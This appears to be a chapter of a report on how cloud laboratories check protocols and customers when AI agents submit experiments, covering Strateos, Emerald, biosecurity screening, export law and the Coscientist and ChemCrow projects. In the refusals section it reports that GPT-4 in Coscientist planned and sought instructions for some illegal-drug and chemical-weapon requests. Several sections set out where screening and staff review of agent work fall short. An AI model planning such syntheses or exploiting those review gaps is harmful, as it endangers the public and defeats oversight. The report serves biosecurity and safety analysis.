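Transcriptic provides an official Python client, separate from the Autoprotocol library, that customers can use from the command line or a notebook. One function in its source code sends a protocol to the server for analysis. Another submits the protocol to create a laboratory run, along with details such as a title and a payment method. Customers can therefore have a protocol analysed without ordering the experiment.

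If the server finds errors, it returns a list of them, each with a message, and the client shows them to the user. Transcriptic wrote in a release note that the analysis command can now handle missing pricing information, so the reply to a successful analysis probably includes a price. It is less clear whether the server also returns warnings, because the client's analysis function has special handling only for errors.

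The server can also reject a submission, with the same status code it uses for analysis errors. So it can apparently refuse a faulty protocol even if the customer skipped the analysis. This is better evidence of a server-side check than anything in Emerald's documentation, although a submission might also fail for other reasons, such as a payment problem.

When the server rejects a submitted protocol, Transcriptic's client code shows a reference to one of its own internal functions instead of the server's explanation. An agent that submits without analysing first would learn that its protocol had failed but not why. This could make it harder for an agent to keep revising a protocol until it passes, but the agent can still get the reasons in full from the analysis function.

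Most of the server's tests are hidden, because the client simply forwards the document. The server can access the inventory and would need to know which instruments are available, so it could check executability much better than the library can. API Evangelist's *Transcriptic*, an automated profile from July 2026, gives the interface a score of zero for both a machine-readable contract and stable error meanings. The scoring is crude, but it fits the client's code, which receives errors as sentences. A language model can probably act on these, but a simple optimisation program would need a fixed code for each fault.

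### Taking 200 microlitres from a well that holds 150

The coffee example shows that catching an error can depend on which layer has the relevant information. Suppose the first well holds 150 microlitres and the protocol requests a transfer of 200 from it.

The format won't reveal the mistake. "200:microliter" is a proper volume, both wells exist, and the document says nothing about the 150.

The library might not reveal it either. When a script refers to an existing plate by its identifier, the library creates a record of the plate with every well's volume blank, so the script has to fill in the 150 from another source. Even then, the function that updates the volume would calculate 150 − 200 = −50 without raising an error. Unless the transfer function checks the source volume, the library will still produce the document.

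Autoprotocol's *Container Helper Functions* describes an optional helper, "volume_check", that would catch this error. It tests whether a script can draw a given amount from a well without touching the dead volume. If the well holds 150 microlitres and the dead volume is 10, the script can draw up to 140, so the helper reports an error for 200. It would also report one for 145, which a simple comparison with 150 would miss. But the protocol's author has to call the helper, and it returns an error message instead of halting the script. The documentation's example adds a line that halts it. If a language model left out that line, the script could continue with the error message unread.

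The server is the natural place for this check because the inventory should record the 150. Strateos probably ran such a check, since an empty well would waste a run, but the client's code doesn't show whether it did. A customer could have found out by submitting the faulty transfer for analysis, without using a robot. Strateos has apparently closed its open-access service, so outsiders can no longer try this.

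If no layer caught the mistake, the robot would probably draw up some air and deliver less coffee than the data record shows. The same could happen even after a perfect server-side check if some coffee had evaporated since the last measurement.

### From the web page to the robots

Strateos tested drug candidates for Amgen, a large biotechnology company, usually every week. By Strateos's account, Amgen's scientists submitted runs through a web application, which managed the inventory and the list of runs. Below it, a proprietary system called SCALE handled the Autoprotocol code, scheduled the tasks and controlled the instruments through device drivers. When a run finished, the platform sent the data straight into Amgen's analysis software.

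Strateos describes no pre-execution check in this account. It has much more to say about post-run quality control. Each plate had 32 control wells, and the companies used them to calculate a score called Z′, which compares the scatter of the controls with the gap between them:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₁ + σ₂) / |μ₁ − μ₂|

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average signals of the two kinds of control, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 100 and 10 and the standard deviations are 4 and 2, then Z′ = 1 − 18/90 = 0.8, which is also the median Strateos reports. A plate needed more than 0.5 to pass, and over 98% of runs did. The companies also ran compounds of known potency and required each result to be within a factor of three of its historical average.

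In the first phase of the work, 85% of runs passed the first time. This rose to 97% in the second phase, after improvements to the assay. Some of the early failures were presumably runs of valid protocols that the machines carried out as written. Checking the protocol would not have caught those failures, which had to be fixed by improving the experiment.

### Choosing from a menu

Most of Amgen's runs repeated an established assay on new compounds. For work like this, a customer can use a client function to launch a stored protocol with only its identifier and a set of parameters, such as which plate to test, instead of sending a full list of instructions each time. The server can analyse the resulting request before the customer submits it, as it does for a protocol written from scratch.

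People had usually tested such a protocol well before it became routine. According to *Transcriptic*, an entry in the Neuroscience Information Framework's catalogue of research tools, the company first ran a proof of concept to measure the method's reliability and sensitivity, then a pilot of four to six weeks with a small number of the customer's real samples, and scaled up once the process was stable. In its later guide for new customers, Strateos says its staff review the protocol and agree a plan of work with the customer before implementing the workflow.

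A fixed menu of stored protocols is itself a safety measure because it reduces what a reviewer has to consider. If a protocol lets the user combine any two of eight reagents, a chemist can review all 28 possible pairs in an afternoon. A catalogue of 1,000 reagents would allow 499,500 pairs. The menu also fixes the order of steps, the temperatures and the containers, unless its author has made them parameters. An agent can still choose a bad experiment, but only from those that somebody has already considered.

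The protection depends on which parameters the protocol's author leaves open. A parameter that accepts any reagent in the catalogue allows most of the half-million pairs again. One that accepts any plate in the inventory lets the agent run an approved procedure on unapproved contents. The protection also depends on who can add protocols to the menu. The client can create a package of protocols and upload new releases of it, so a stored protocol may be the customer's own work, untested by Strateos. An operator who wants to keep an agent within the menu should make sure the agent's login can't upload protocols.

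The drawback is that the agent can't invent a method. It can look for the best dose or the best protein, which suits optimisation programs like the one in the SAMPLE campaign, but a person has to write and test a new protocol before the agent can try an idea that needs an extra washing step. If that takes as long as Transcriptic's pilots did, the agent waits more than a month for a step it could have designed in seconds. This hardly matters for routine screening, but it removes much of the benefit of using a language model whose main attraction is that it proposes unusual experiments.

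### Chemistry at the San Diego site

Strateos's laboratory in Menlo Park mostly ran biology experiments. The company also built an automated synthesis laboratory in San Diego with the drug company Eli Lilly. The hazards there are different because making new compounds involves reactive reagents and flammable solvents.

The Autoprotocol library reveals little about how reactions would be checked at the Lilly laboratory. It has instructions for incubating, shaking, evaporating and building short strands of DNA, but none for organic synthesis in general. A user could still describe a simple reaction by adding two reagents to a well and warming it. The library would check the volumes and the container, but not whether the mixture gives off gas. Any judgement about reaction hazards at the laboratory must therefore have come from somewhere else, such as the chemists, Strateos's staff or private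 software. It is unclear how they divided that work, and the laboratory's existence shouldn't count as evidence of an automated reaction-safety check.

### Compared with Emerald's design

Emerald's functions describe whole experiments, so its software can test whether a column suits a solvent or whether a gradient adds up. Autoprotocol describes movements without their purpose, which makes it easier to use across laboratories but gives a checker less information. Emerald also publishes its messages, while Strateos kept the equivalent rules on its server. However, there is better evidence that Strateos's server could refuse a faulty protocol at submission. A laboratory designing a filter for agents would want rules as detailed as Emerald's and a server that can refuse protocols at submission, like Strateos's.

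### What LabOP adds

Two Strateos employees helped write the 2023 paper by Bartley and colleagues that introduces the Laboratory Open Protocol language (LabOP). LabOP borrows its basic laboratory operations from Autoprotocol and can export protocols to that format or to written instructions for people. The paper notes that checking matters because a faulty protocol could damage equipment or endanger staff.

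LabOP has formal rules for what makes a protocol complete and consistent, and a program can apply them automatically. In the paper's example, the validator reports a fault because the user has created a start, an end and some parameters but hasn't connected them. This is a form check, but it is more thorough than the Autoprotocol library's because it checks how the whole protocol fits together, not just individual instructions.

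LabOP translates a protocol by simulating its execution step by step, and it could track the volume in every well as it does so. For the coffee transfer, it would start at 150 microlitres, subtract 200 and flag the negative result. It could also catch the two 60-microlitre additions that would overfill a 90-microlitre well. Bartley and colleagues say developers can use simulation to build checks for overfilling, but they don't demonstrate one. Their goals include reasoning about what the samples contain, which a check for dangerous mixtures would need.

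LabOP also allows branches, so a protocol can repeat a measurement if the first one is out of range, and a person can make that decision as a quality-control step. This gives LabOP some of the flexibility that Autoprotocol lacks, but a checker then has to consider every path. A protocol with ten independent yes-or-no decisions has 1,024 paths, and a simulation that follows only one could miss a branch that overfills a well.

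## Review of hazards and misuse by intake rules, staff and customer screening

Most of the rules that Emerald and Strateos have written into software check whether a protocol is well formed and can be executed. Someone must still judge whether an experiment could hurt people and whether the customer should be running it. At a university, a supervisor, a safety officer and a biosafety committee usually share that work. A cloud laboratory has to make these judgments about strangers, relying on its safety data about materials, conversations between customers and staff, and what it learns about a customer when opening the account.

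### The safety fields on a sample's record

Emerald Cloud Lab's software can only use a material that has a record in the company's database. Emerald's *UploadSpecies* describes the function that creates a record for an animal, plant, fungus or microorganism. The function has 23 options, most of them about safety or handling. Emerald evidently uses one template for organisms and chemicals, because the options for a species include whether it is a strong acid and whether it ignites on contact with air. Emerald's *UploadSampleModel* covers prepared materials, such as a mixture of methanol and water, and groups its options under the same headings for health, safety and compatibility.

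Most of the fields tell people and machines how to handle, store or dispose of a substance. A user can mark it as needing a ventilated enclosure or a dark room, or as safe to pour down the drain. Another field gives the hazard class for transport. Methanol is marked because liquid-handling robots cannot draw it up reliably, which is a matter of executability rather than hazard. The record can also hold the substance's rating on the US National Fire Protection Association's hazard diamond, which scores health, flammability and reactivity separately.

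Emerald Cloud Lab uses the HazardousBan field to mark substances it currently bans from all samples because the facility isn't yet equipped to handle them. It doesn't explain how it enforces the ban, but the software or the staff probably stop any experiment that uses such a substance, since the field would otherwise have little purpose. A missing safety data sheet, the standard summary of a chemical's dangers, may also hold up a request, since SLL requires one when it detects that a substance is hazardous.

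Both functions build the record from information that the user provides. Emerald has presumably filled in the fields for common solvents itself. For a compound that a customer has just made, the customer has to supply the information, though a language model that writes SLL could in principle supply it too. If the model guessed that a compound was not flammable, later steps that read the field would use that guess. Emerald may well review new records, but it doesn't mention a review when it describes either function. It does allow a record to include unknowns, and one of its examples is a bottle of 99% methanol whose remaining 1% is an unknown impurity.

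The form's biosafety field accepts the four standard levels, from BSL-1, for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, to BSL-4, for the most dangerous pathogens. The inclusion of BSL-4 doesn't mean that Emerald takes BSL-4 work. It remains unclear which levels Emerald, Strateos or Ginkgo accept, and whether any of them has a written rule on when staff must read a protocol before it runs.

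Even complete and accurate records would not describe what happens when a substance is mixed with another reagent, because none of the 23 options covers this. Twelve describe pure samples of a substance. Some cover its behaviour in air or water, and one lists the equipment materials it would damage.

### Gas in a closed vial

Suppose an agent wants to dissolve 1 millimole (about a tenth of a gram) of sodium carbonate, or washing soda. It asks for 3 millilitres of dilute hydrochloric acid, more than enough to react with all the carbonate, in a capped 8-millilitre vial. That leaves about 5 millilitres of air, the headspace, above the liquid.

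Acid turns carbonate into water and carbon dioxide:

CO₃²⁻ + 2H⁺ → H₂O + CO₂

One millimole of carbonate gives one millimole of gas, which would take up about 24 millilitres at room temperature and normal pressure. In the capped vial it has only 5. The ideal gas law gives the increase in pressure if none of the gas dissolves:

ΔP = nRT / V = (0.001 × 0.0821 × 293) / 0.005 ≈ 4.8 atmospheres

In practice some of the gas would dissolve, which would bring the pressure increase down to about 3 atmospheres once the vial had settled. An ordinary screw-cap vial isn't made for either pressure. The cap might leak, acid might spray out when a technician opened the vial, or at worst the glass might break.

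The protocol could pass all the usual checks, since the liquid fills less than half the vial, the temperature is ordinary, the vial fits its rack and the acid doesn't attack glass. Emerald's rule on the order of acids wouldn't help, because the agent already adds the acid last. The safety fields could also all be correct. Sodium carbonate doesn't burn, fume or react violently with water, and dilute hydrochloric acid is among the most familiar liquids in a laboratory. In an open tube, the same mixture would fizz briefly and do no harm.

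A programmer could write a rule for this case that checks for an acid, a carbonate and a closed container in the same step, calculates the gas produced as above and compares the pressure with the container's limit. Without the calculation, the rule would also reject harmless work, because a tenth as much carbonate would add only about half an atmosphere. Emerald already holds most of the inputs, but the software would first have to predict the products of any reaction that nobody has listed.

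### What the staff are in a position to notice

A chemist who read the carbonate protocol would probably see the problem at once. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a March 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that cloud laboratory staff do ask customers about their protocols and goals, and that anyone hoping to make a pathogen would face some awkward conversations. To get a protocol running, the customer has to confirm that it suits the instruments, write it in the provider's own software and usually make several attempts with the provider's team. The post quotes Tessa Alexanian, who wrote a primer on cloud laboratories for policymakers, as saying that getting started looks more like "establish a client relationship" than opening an account and placing an order.

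This differs considerably from the Guardian's picture of a laboratory open in theory to anyone with a laptop and a credit card. Older evidence is closer to the post's account. Ireland reported in 2022 that Emerald required new users to complete a walk-through and tutorials, and that Strateos's application scientists helped set up complex bespoke work. Price also keeps out casual users. According to the post, Emerald's contracts reportedly cost more than $250,000 a year. The academic rate Ireland gave comes to $288,000.

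These conversations mostly take place before the first experiment or when a customer wants something new. They suit a pharmaceutical company that will run one assay for a year. They work less well for an agent that writes a different protocol every night, because the staff who approved the project in January may never see what the agent submits in June. Avoiding such conversations was also part of Emerald's appeal to Pragma Bio.

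Technicians see each experiment as a series of tasks. The one who loads the carbonate vial might know only that each capped vial in a rack needs 3 millilitres of a clear liquid. A good technician may still ask about the task, which is a real safeguard, but its strength depends on training and on whether the company welcomes the interruption.

*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) reports that many cloud laboratories show users their data in near-real time, and that users can often adjust the experiment or add instructions after it has started. A review that covers only the original submission would miss those changes. If an agent revises its plan after every reading, they could make up most of the experiment.

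### What the company knows about the customer

Brockmann and colleagues, who work with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), used cloud laboratories as a case study in applying export controls. Their study appeared in the paper series of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of think tanks. They describe an ordinary sign-up process in which users give personal details, a commercial or academic affiliation and a means of payment. Checking customers against this information is called "know your customer", a term from banking. They doubt that providers can verify much of the information, and they expect the check to hinder a small group more than a state, which could place its request through a genuine university.

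*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) makes a good argument for checking the people who use AI tools to design proteins. The usual safeguard is to inspect what users ask for, but the paper argues that this is unsuited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. It proposes three tiers of user verification and monitoring, the first of which relies on research institutions to vouch for their members.

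Cloud laboratories could borrow this quite easily, since many of their users already come through an institution. It would need some care, because a university can confirm that thousands of people are enrolled without knowing much about what any of them intends to make. When Carnegie Mellon asked Emerald for its own laboratory, Emerald's chief executive told Ireland that the plan was to offer it to all the university's students and staff.

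None of these schemes was designed for customers who use AI agents. The account holder may be a respectable chemist with a verified address, while a language model chooses the experiments. Customer screening then establishes who is responsible for the agent, which is useful if something goes wrong. The laboratory still can't tell from it what the agent will request, so it would have to examine the experiments too.

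### Screening the experiment

Brockmann and colleagues at SIPRI report that press coverage and articles about security led some cloud laboratories to screen the types of experiment that customers request. This does not show how many providers screen or how well. A request that names a listed pathogen, toxin or chemical-weapon precursor is an obvious warning sign, but beyond those lists Brockmann and colleagues see few indicators that would separate a covert weapons programme from legitimate research.

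Their source for the providers' response was a 2024 commentary by Lee and Del Castello of RAND, an American research institute, which called in its title for standardised biosecurity measures at cloud laboratories. Without a common standard, a customer whom one company turns away can try another. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* makes the same point and suggests checking customers and screening the DNA or RNA in a request as well as the protocol. It also gives a more practical reason for screening, which is that a company whose engineers work among the instruments will want to know if somebody is growing a pathogen on them.

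How hard it would be to agree on a standard depends partly on how many organisations would have to sign it. According to the post, a 2025 RAND report identified 15 cloud-laboratory organisations worldwide, but most are probably internal platforms closed to outside scientists. The post names only Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo as the main commercial services. Strateos has apparently left the open-access business, so a standard that covered Emerald and Ginkgo would reach a good part of the current American market. It would do less about providers elsewhere, or about contract research organisations, which the post describes as the greater concern.

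James Zou of Stanford University discussed AutoDNA, an automated laboratory in Shanghai, in a 2026 commentary in *Nature*. AutoDNA's agents test their instrument code in a simulation before running it. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) quotes the commentary's central statement: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Turner explains that such a simulation might catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument, but that detecting misuse requires a separate assessment of the proposed work. Zou recommends screening experiments before anyone carries them out.

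The distinction is sound, and the carbonate vial suggests dividing operational safety further. The agent in that example has no bad purpose, and a simulation that tracked only volumes and movements would show no problem. A laboratory with a thorough simulation and a good misuse screen could therefore still burst the vial, unless someone also considered the chemistry.

AutoDNA's developers seem to accept that a simulation would not be enough. Haibo Chen, one of them, said the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to pause experiments in progress. He was replying to Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist who objected that a person could set up the system and then lose track of it. Turner would add access controls and a record of who authorised each experiment. He also wants developers to test whether the screening in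 a complete system detects prohibited experiments, which is a fairer test than asking a language model whether it would help.

### The cost of looking

One reasonable objection to having a reviewer check every protocol is that the present danger may be small. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues that work on pathogens tends to be bespoke and small in scale, while cloud laboratories are best at running one procedure many times. It does express concern that cloud laboratories could be used to gather data for improving a pathogen, but ranks this risk well below others in biosecurity. Brockmann and colleagues are more concerned, though they too say that a cloud laboratory would help with only some steps of a weapons programme, and that users still need practical laboratory knowledge to plan an experiment and see where it might fail.

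The other objection is that screening would produce too many false alarms, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. If ten protocols in a batch of a million were malicious, and a screen caught nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, reviewers would receive about 10,000 harmless protocols along with the nine malicious ones. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's work. Reviewers would probably read less closely after so many false alarms.

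Real screens may do better or worse than 1%. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a hackathon prototype that sorts submitted protocols for human review. Gault expects false positives when a harmless protocol contains words that resemble risk terms. This would be a nuisance in biology, where an ordinary vaccine study can contain many such words.

Review also causes delays, which matter especially when an agent runs the campaign. If a campaign has 20 rounds and a person takes a day to approve each one, review adds 20 days to work that the machines might finish in two weeks. Customers would resent the delay and might leave a provider that reviewed everything for one that didn't.

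Review looks more worthwhile for hazards than for misuse. Honest mistakes are much more common than malicious customers, so a larger share of the alarms would be real, and customers have good reason to welcome them. A menu of stored protocols, as at Strateos, would also reduce the reviewers' work. A reviewer could approve a carbonate procedure for vented vials up to a certain quantity, and the agent could then repeat it overnight without another review.

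### Which laws apply

Ordinary laboratory rules apply to cloud laboratories. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes federal statutes, regulations and guidelines on biosafety and biosecurity in research laboratories. Workplace rules require a written chemical hygiene plan, and a separate federal programme covers certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. These rules mostly concern what a laboratory holds and how its staff work, and they do not specify how closely it must examine an outside user's protocol.

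Export controls more closely fit the relationship between a laboratory and its remote customers. Brockmann and colleagues examine them using the EU's regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the lists of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. A customer who ships a listed pathogen or precursor to a laboratory in another country may need a licence, and so may a laboratory that ships a product back. Unlisted items can also need one if the exporter knows, or the authorities have warned, that the items may be for a weapons programme.

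The law is less clear when only data crosses the border. A protocol could count as controlled technical information, but this is unlikely according to the SIPRI paper, and much of what a cloud laboratory produces may fall under an exemption for basic research. States also disagree on whether giving a foreign customer access to controlled software over the internet is an export at all. A licensing officer might therefore never review an experiment that uses the laboratory's own reagents and returns only data.

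Staff review can raise licensing questions, because technical assistance can itself require a licence and automated laboratory services don't fit easily into the usual definitions of it. According to Brockmann and colleagues, whether a service counts as technical assistance becomes a more pressing question if the provider's staff help the customer design the experiment. A company might decide it is safer to give less advice, although the scientist who gives advice is also the person most likely to notice that something is wrong. Clear guidance from licensing authorities would help. Brockmann and colleagues also recommend that governments approach cloud laboratories directly, since young companies often don't know their legal duties.

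It is unclear whether any newer law specifically requires cloud laboratories to screen customers or protocols. Gene synthesis, or making DNA to order, is a useful comparison because policymakers have paid it much more attention. *Competitive Compliance* (February 2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, stated that the United States had no universal requirement to screen DNA orders. Recipients of federal research money had to buy from companies that screen, but experts estimated that 20% of orders still went unscreened. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise notes that US frameworks don't bind all private DNA providers. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds uneven uptake worldwide, with many providers in poorer countries under no explicit mandate. Cloud laboratories are a smaller and newer industry, so it would be surprising if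 they were under a stricter rule.

Where export law does apply, a cloud laboratory produces unusually good evidence because it records each action in code, together with the data, so investigators can reconstruct an experiment long afterwards. Proving guilt is harder because prosecutors in many countries must show that the exporter intended to break the rules. Brockmann and colleagues expect this to be difficult when human involvement ends with the initial code. If a language model wrote that code as well, the prosecutor would have to show what the account holder knew about it.

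## Coscientist at Emerald Cloud Lab and ChemCrow on IBM's RoboRXN

In 2023 two research groups connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, to laboratories that accept experiments over the internet. Coscientist, from Carnegie Mellon University, wrote code for Emerald Cloud Lab. ChemCrow, from the Swiss university EPFL, the University of Rochester and IBM, sent syntheses to IBM's RoboRXN robot. Both systems are now dated, because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4 and later projects, such as GPT-5's work at Ginkgo, involve far more experiments. They are still worth studying because the researchers describe what happened when a language model's protocol reached somebody else's equipment.

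Together, the two groups report five experiments on the remote platforms, one at Emerald and four on RoboRXN. These five successes show that the approach can work, but they are too few to establish how often it fails.

### A planner with four commands

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, describe Coscientist as a group of modules around a "Planner". The Planner is a copy of GPT-4 that receives a request in ordinary language and works towards it by issuing commands. It has four:

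- GOOGLE passes a question to another language model, which searches the web, reads pages and returns an answer.
- PYTHON runs a calculation, such as how much of each reagent a reaction needs.
- DOCUMENTATION looks up how to operate a piece of equipment.
- EXPERIMENT sends finished code to the equipment, or gives a person written instructions.

The Planner receives the output of each command, including any error, as a new message. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), an early version of the work, shows how the Planner used these messages. The Planner wrote a calculation that relied on SymPy, a mathematics package missing from the computer. After the error message, it rewrote the calculation without SymPy. The new code ran but displayed nothing, because the Planner had left out the instruction to print the answer,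 so it revised the code again. A program that checked only for error messages would have accepted the code that displayed nothing.

Coscientist ran its Python code in a Docker container, an isolated environment that protects the user's computer from unexpected actions. The EXPERIMENT command can't be isolated this way because it has to act on real equipment, so any protection must come from the equipment or the laboratory that owns it.

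### Learning Symbolic Lab Language from the manual

Boiko and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did not know SLL, so they supplied Emerald's documentation and studied three tasks separately: choosing a function, writing the code and finding a sample.

Coscientist chose a function by comparing embeddings of the Planner's query with embeddings of the descriptions of 114 Emerald experiment functions. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so texts about similar things get similar numbers. A query about analysing a mixture "to see what is in it" would retrieve functions such as chromatography. The researchers report that Coscientist identified the right functions in every case, but the examples they show are simple requests, which are easier than choosing among several plausible techniques.

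A separate copy of GPT-4 read the full documentation of the chosen function and summarised it, keeping the syntax, options and instruments. The Planner then used the summary to write the function call. Summarising got around the limit on how much text the model could read at once, but a summary that keeps the syntax may omit the documentation's advice. For instance, Emerald advises filtering samples, but ignoring this advice produces no error message. If the summary left it out, no later step would give the Planner that information.

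For the third task, the researchers gave Coscientist a catalogue of 1,110 kinds of sample that Emerald keeps. A search for "Acetonitrile", a common solvent, returned all the relevant entries. Searching the catalogue prevents the language model from requesting samples that have no record, which it would often do if it guessed at names. The model still has to decide whether acetonitrile is the right solvent.

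### The caffeine run

Boiko and colleagues report running only one experiment at Emerald, a liquid chromatography measurement of a caffeine standard. Coscientist wrote a call to the function ExperimentHPLC, and Emerald ran it successfully. The article's example of such a call specifies only a sample and an instrument. Emerald's software selected the column, the mobile phases (the solvents that carry the sample) and the gradient.

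The code was valid and the instrument ran it, but an air bubble entered with the caffeine and was visible in the results. The researchers concluded that cloud laboratories need automated quality control. They also wrote that Coscientist would have to choose or refine more settings in follow-up experiments to get better results.

The code may have been correct. A bubble can come from a leak, a temperature change, solvent with too much dissolved gas, or air left in the tubing after a bottle change, and the same protocol could run cleanly the next day. A pre-execution check compares a request with rules and records, so it can't detect a bubble that hasn't formed yet.

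One possible exception is that the tube held too little liquid and the needle might have drawn up air, which a check on the sample's volume could have warned of. The article does not give the bubble's cause. Emerald's current volume check lets such a request proceed, so even this kind of bubble could still form.

The caffeine run was also an easy test for the checks. Most of Emerald's messages for chromatography concern options that conflict with each other or with the equipment, and a call that sets almost no options can't trigger many of them. If GPT-4 had specified a gradient, a column, a temperature and an injection table, it would have had dozens of chances to make a mistake that the software might catch. The article mentions no rejected drafts. The run shows that GPT-4 could write a short valid call and that Emerald's defaults were good enough to produce data, but it provides almost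 no evidence of how well the checks would handle a language model's errors.

Leaving the detailed settings to Emerald may nonetheless be a sensible way to use an agent. Emerald has better information about its columns than GPT-4 had, and the agent can't make a mistake in a setting that the laboratory chooses. However, the laboratory's defaults may not suit a particular sample.

### A detector that looks for bubbles afterwards

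Emerald now uses a machine-learning model to look for air bubbles. Gusev, Kline and colleagues trained it on pressure traces, which record the instrument's pressure throughout a run (*Machine learning anomaly detection of automated HPLC experiments in the cloud laboratory*, 2025). Air compresses much more easily than liquid, so a bubble makes the pressure waver in a recognisable way.

The researchers started with 25,423 past runs, very few of them labelled. A human expert found 93 with bubbles. A program trained on those selected other traces that it classified as affected or could not classify confidently, and the expert checked them. This raised the number of known cases to 567 and, after another round, to 700. The final training data contained the 700 affected traces and 7,000 normal ones, although the expert had examined only 261 of the normal traces. An earlier model had rated the rest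 as very unlikely to contain a bubble.

After installing the detector at Emerald, the team tested it on 967 new runs, all of which an expert labelled. The detector agreed with the expert 96% of the time. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed bubbles and false alarms, was 0.92:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of bubbles correctly flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of bubbles missed.

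These figures also give a rough estimate of how common bubbles were. An accuracy of 96% means about 39 mistakes in 967 runs, so FP + FN ≈ 39. If the F1 score refers to the affected runs, as it normally does, then 2TP ≈ 0.92 × 39 / 0.08 ≈ 449, and TP ≈ 224. Adding the missed cases gives between 224 and 263 affected runs, or about a quarter of the total. Because the published figures are rounded, the share could be as low as a fifth or as high as a third, but either is far above the 1% that the researchers had assumed at the start. Gusev and colleagues also remark that bubbles were more frequent than they expected. The test runs may not be typical of the whole laboratory, but this estimate makes the bubble in Coscientist's only run look less like bad luck.

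The team was surprised by the number of bubbles and compared eight instruments, each with at least 100 runs. One stood out, and the laboratory traced the problem to faulty check valves, the parts that normally stop liquid from flowing backwards in the pump. High bubble readings became less common after the laboratory replaced the valves. Emerald tests its instruments with known standards every week or month, and the researchers believe the detector is more sensitive to this kind of fault than those tests are. One broken instrument is weak evidence for a general claim, but the reasoning is sound because every customer's run also tests the machine.

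A flagged run can still contain good data. Judging by the runs on known standards, more than 90% of bubbles don't appreciably affect the result. An agent that discarded every flagged run would therefore waste a lot of good data, but ignoring the flags could lead it to base its next experiments on a false peak. Gusev and colleagues point out that an optimisation program misled in this way may need several more rounds to recover.

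The detector also works too late to save a run, because it does not stop the instrument and only adds a probability to the experiment's record once the data reach Emerald's database. The laboratory can usually repeat a small analytical injection, but a preparative run can use up the whole sample and leave nothing to inject. The researchers suggest that a later version could work on each run separately and trigger an automatic repeat.

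Five of the seven authors worked for Emerald Cloud Lab or Emerald Therapeutics. They have published the code and trained models, so other laboratories can try the detector on their own instruments.

*AEGIS* (2026) combines protocol validation with a camera that watches the pipette tips while a liquid-handling robot works, and was tested on faults including air bubbles. In a live demonstration, the system caught a missing tip in all five attempts, but caught only three of five cases in which the robot failed to draw up red dye. Five attempts at each are too few to give a reliable success rate. Unlike Emerald's detector, this approach could let someone stop the run before the next step uses the wrong volume.

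### The coupling reactions ran on a local robot

Coscientist is best known for carrying out Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions, which use a palladium catalyst to join two carbon-based molecules. The reactions ran on a local Opentrons OT-2, a small pipetting robot that users program in Python, not at Emerald, though the same article covers the work there. People moved the plates by hand, but Boiko and colleagues state that no human took part in the decisions.

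The article also reports that Coscientist improved reaction conditions over as many as 20 rounds. In each round, the model chose a combination of reagents, and the researchers looked up the yield in a published dataset instead of running the reaction in a laboratory.

For the coupling reactions, the researchers deliberately included a heater-shaker that Opentrons had released after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist searched the web for suitable conditions, chose reagents from those on the plate, calculated the volumes and wrote a protocol. It got the name of one of the heater-shaker's methods wrong, then corrected it after consulting the documentation, and the new protocol ran. The researchers analyzed the mixtures and found the expected product of each reaction.

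A form check is well suited to catching a wrong method name because the robot's software has a fixed list of methods, and the documentation gives the correct name. The correction also did not change the chemistry. If Coscientist had used a valid method name with an unsuitable temperature, the software might have accepted the protocol, provided the heater could reach that temperature.

Another reason the episode is weak evidence about cloud laboratories is that the researchers controlled both the agent and the robot, so no outside party decided whether to accept the protocol. The episode showed that GPT-4 could use documentation to repair code, which would help at Emerald too, but it didn't test a server-side check.

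### Refusals, and ties to Emerald

In the early version of their work, Boiko and colleagues tested whether the agent would help make illegal drugs and chemical weapons, but carried out none of the syntheses. For four of 11 requests, the agent produced a plan and began looking for instructions to execute it. It refused the other seven, mostly after reading about the substance on the web. The researchers concluded that its refusals depended largely on recognising substances already known to be harmful, and recommended that specialists review sensitive experiments before they are run.

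They also argued that a fully monitored cloud laboratory is safer than a machine that is merely connected to the internet, because the large providers screen and monitor what customers do. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. None of the requests went to Emerald. The results describe GPT-4 in spring 2023 with one set of instructions, and don't show whether Emerald would have noticed a plan the model had agreed to write.

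Several people involved had ties to Emerald. Ben Kline, a co-author of the *Nature* article, is an Emerald employee and worked on the documentation search that let Coscientist write SLL. Brian Frezza, an Emerald co-founder, was among the staff who helped the researchers process the documentation and run experiments. Gabe Gomes, who led the project, joined Emerald's AI advisory board after the experiments. He and Daniil Boiko founded a company that works on AI for research. Kline and Frezza later helped write the study of the bubble detector.

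These ties give little reason to doubt the caffeine run, a modest result with a visible flaw that the researchers reported themselves. They matter more for anyone who expects the same result from public documentation alone, because Coscientist's developers could ask Emerald's staff for help. Outsiders also can't repeat the work exactly, because Boiko and colleagues published a simpler version and withheld the full code and prompts on safety grounds until the United States regulates AI in science. The journal's reviewers had access to the working system.

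### How ChemCrow got a synthesis accepted

Coscientist's caffeine call contained little for Emerald's checks to reject. ChemCrow is a better case for studying rejections because its developers describe how the laboratory's platform found faults in procedures and how the agent responded.

Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, gave GPT-4 a set of 18 tools, including literature search, software for predicting reactions and a connection to RoboRXN. At each step, the model writes its reasoning and names a tool and the input for it. A program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then decides what to do next.

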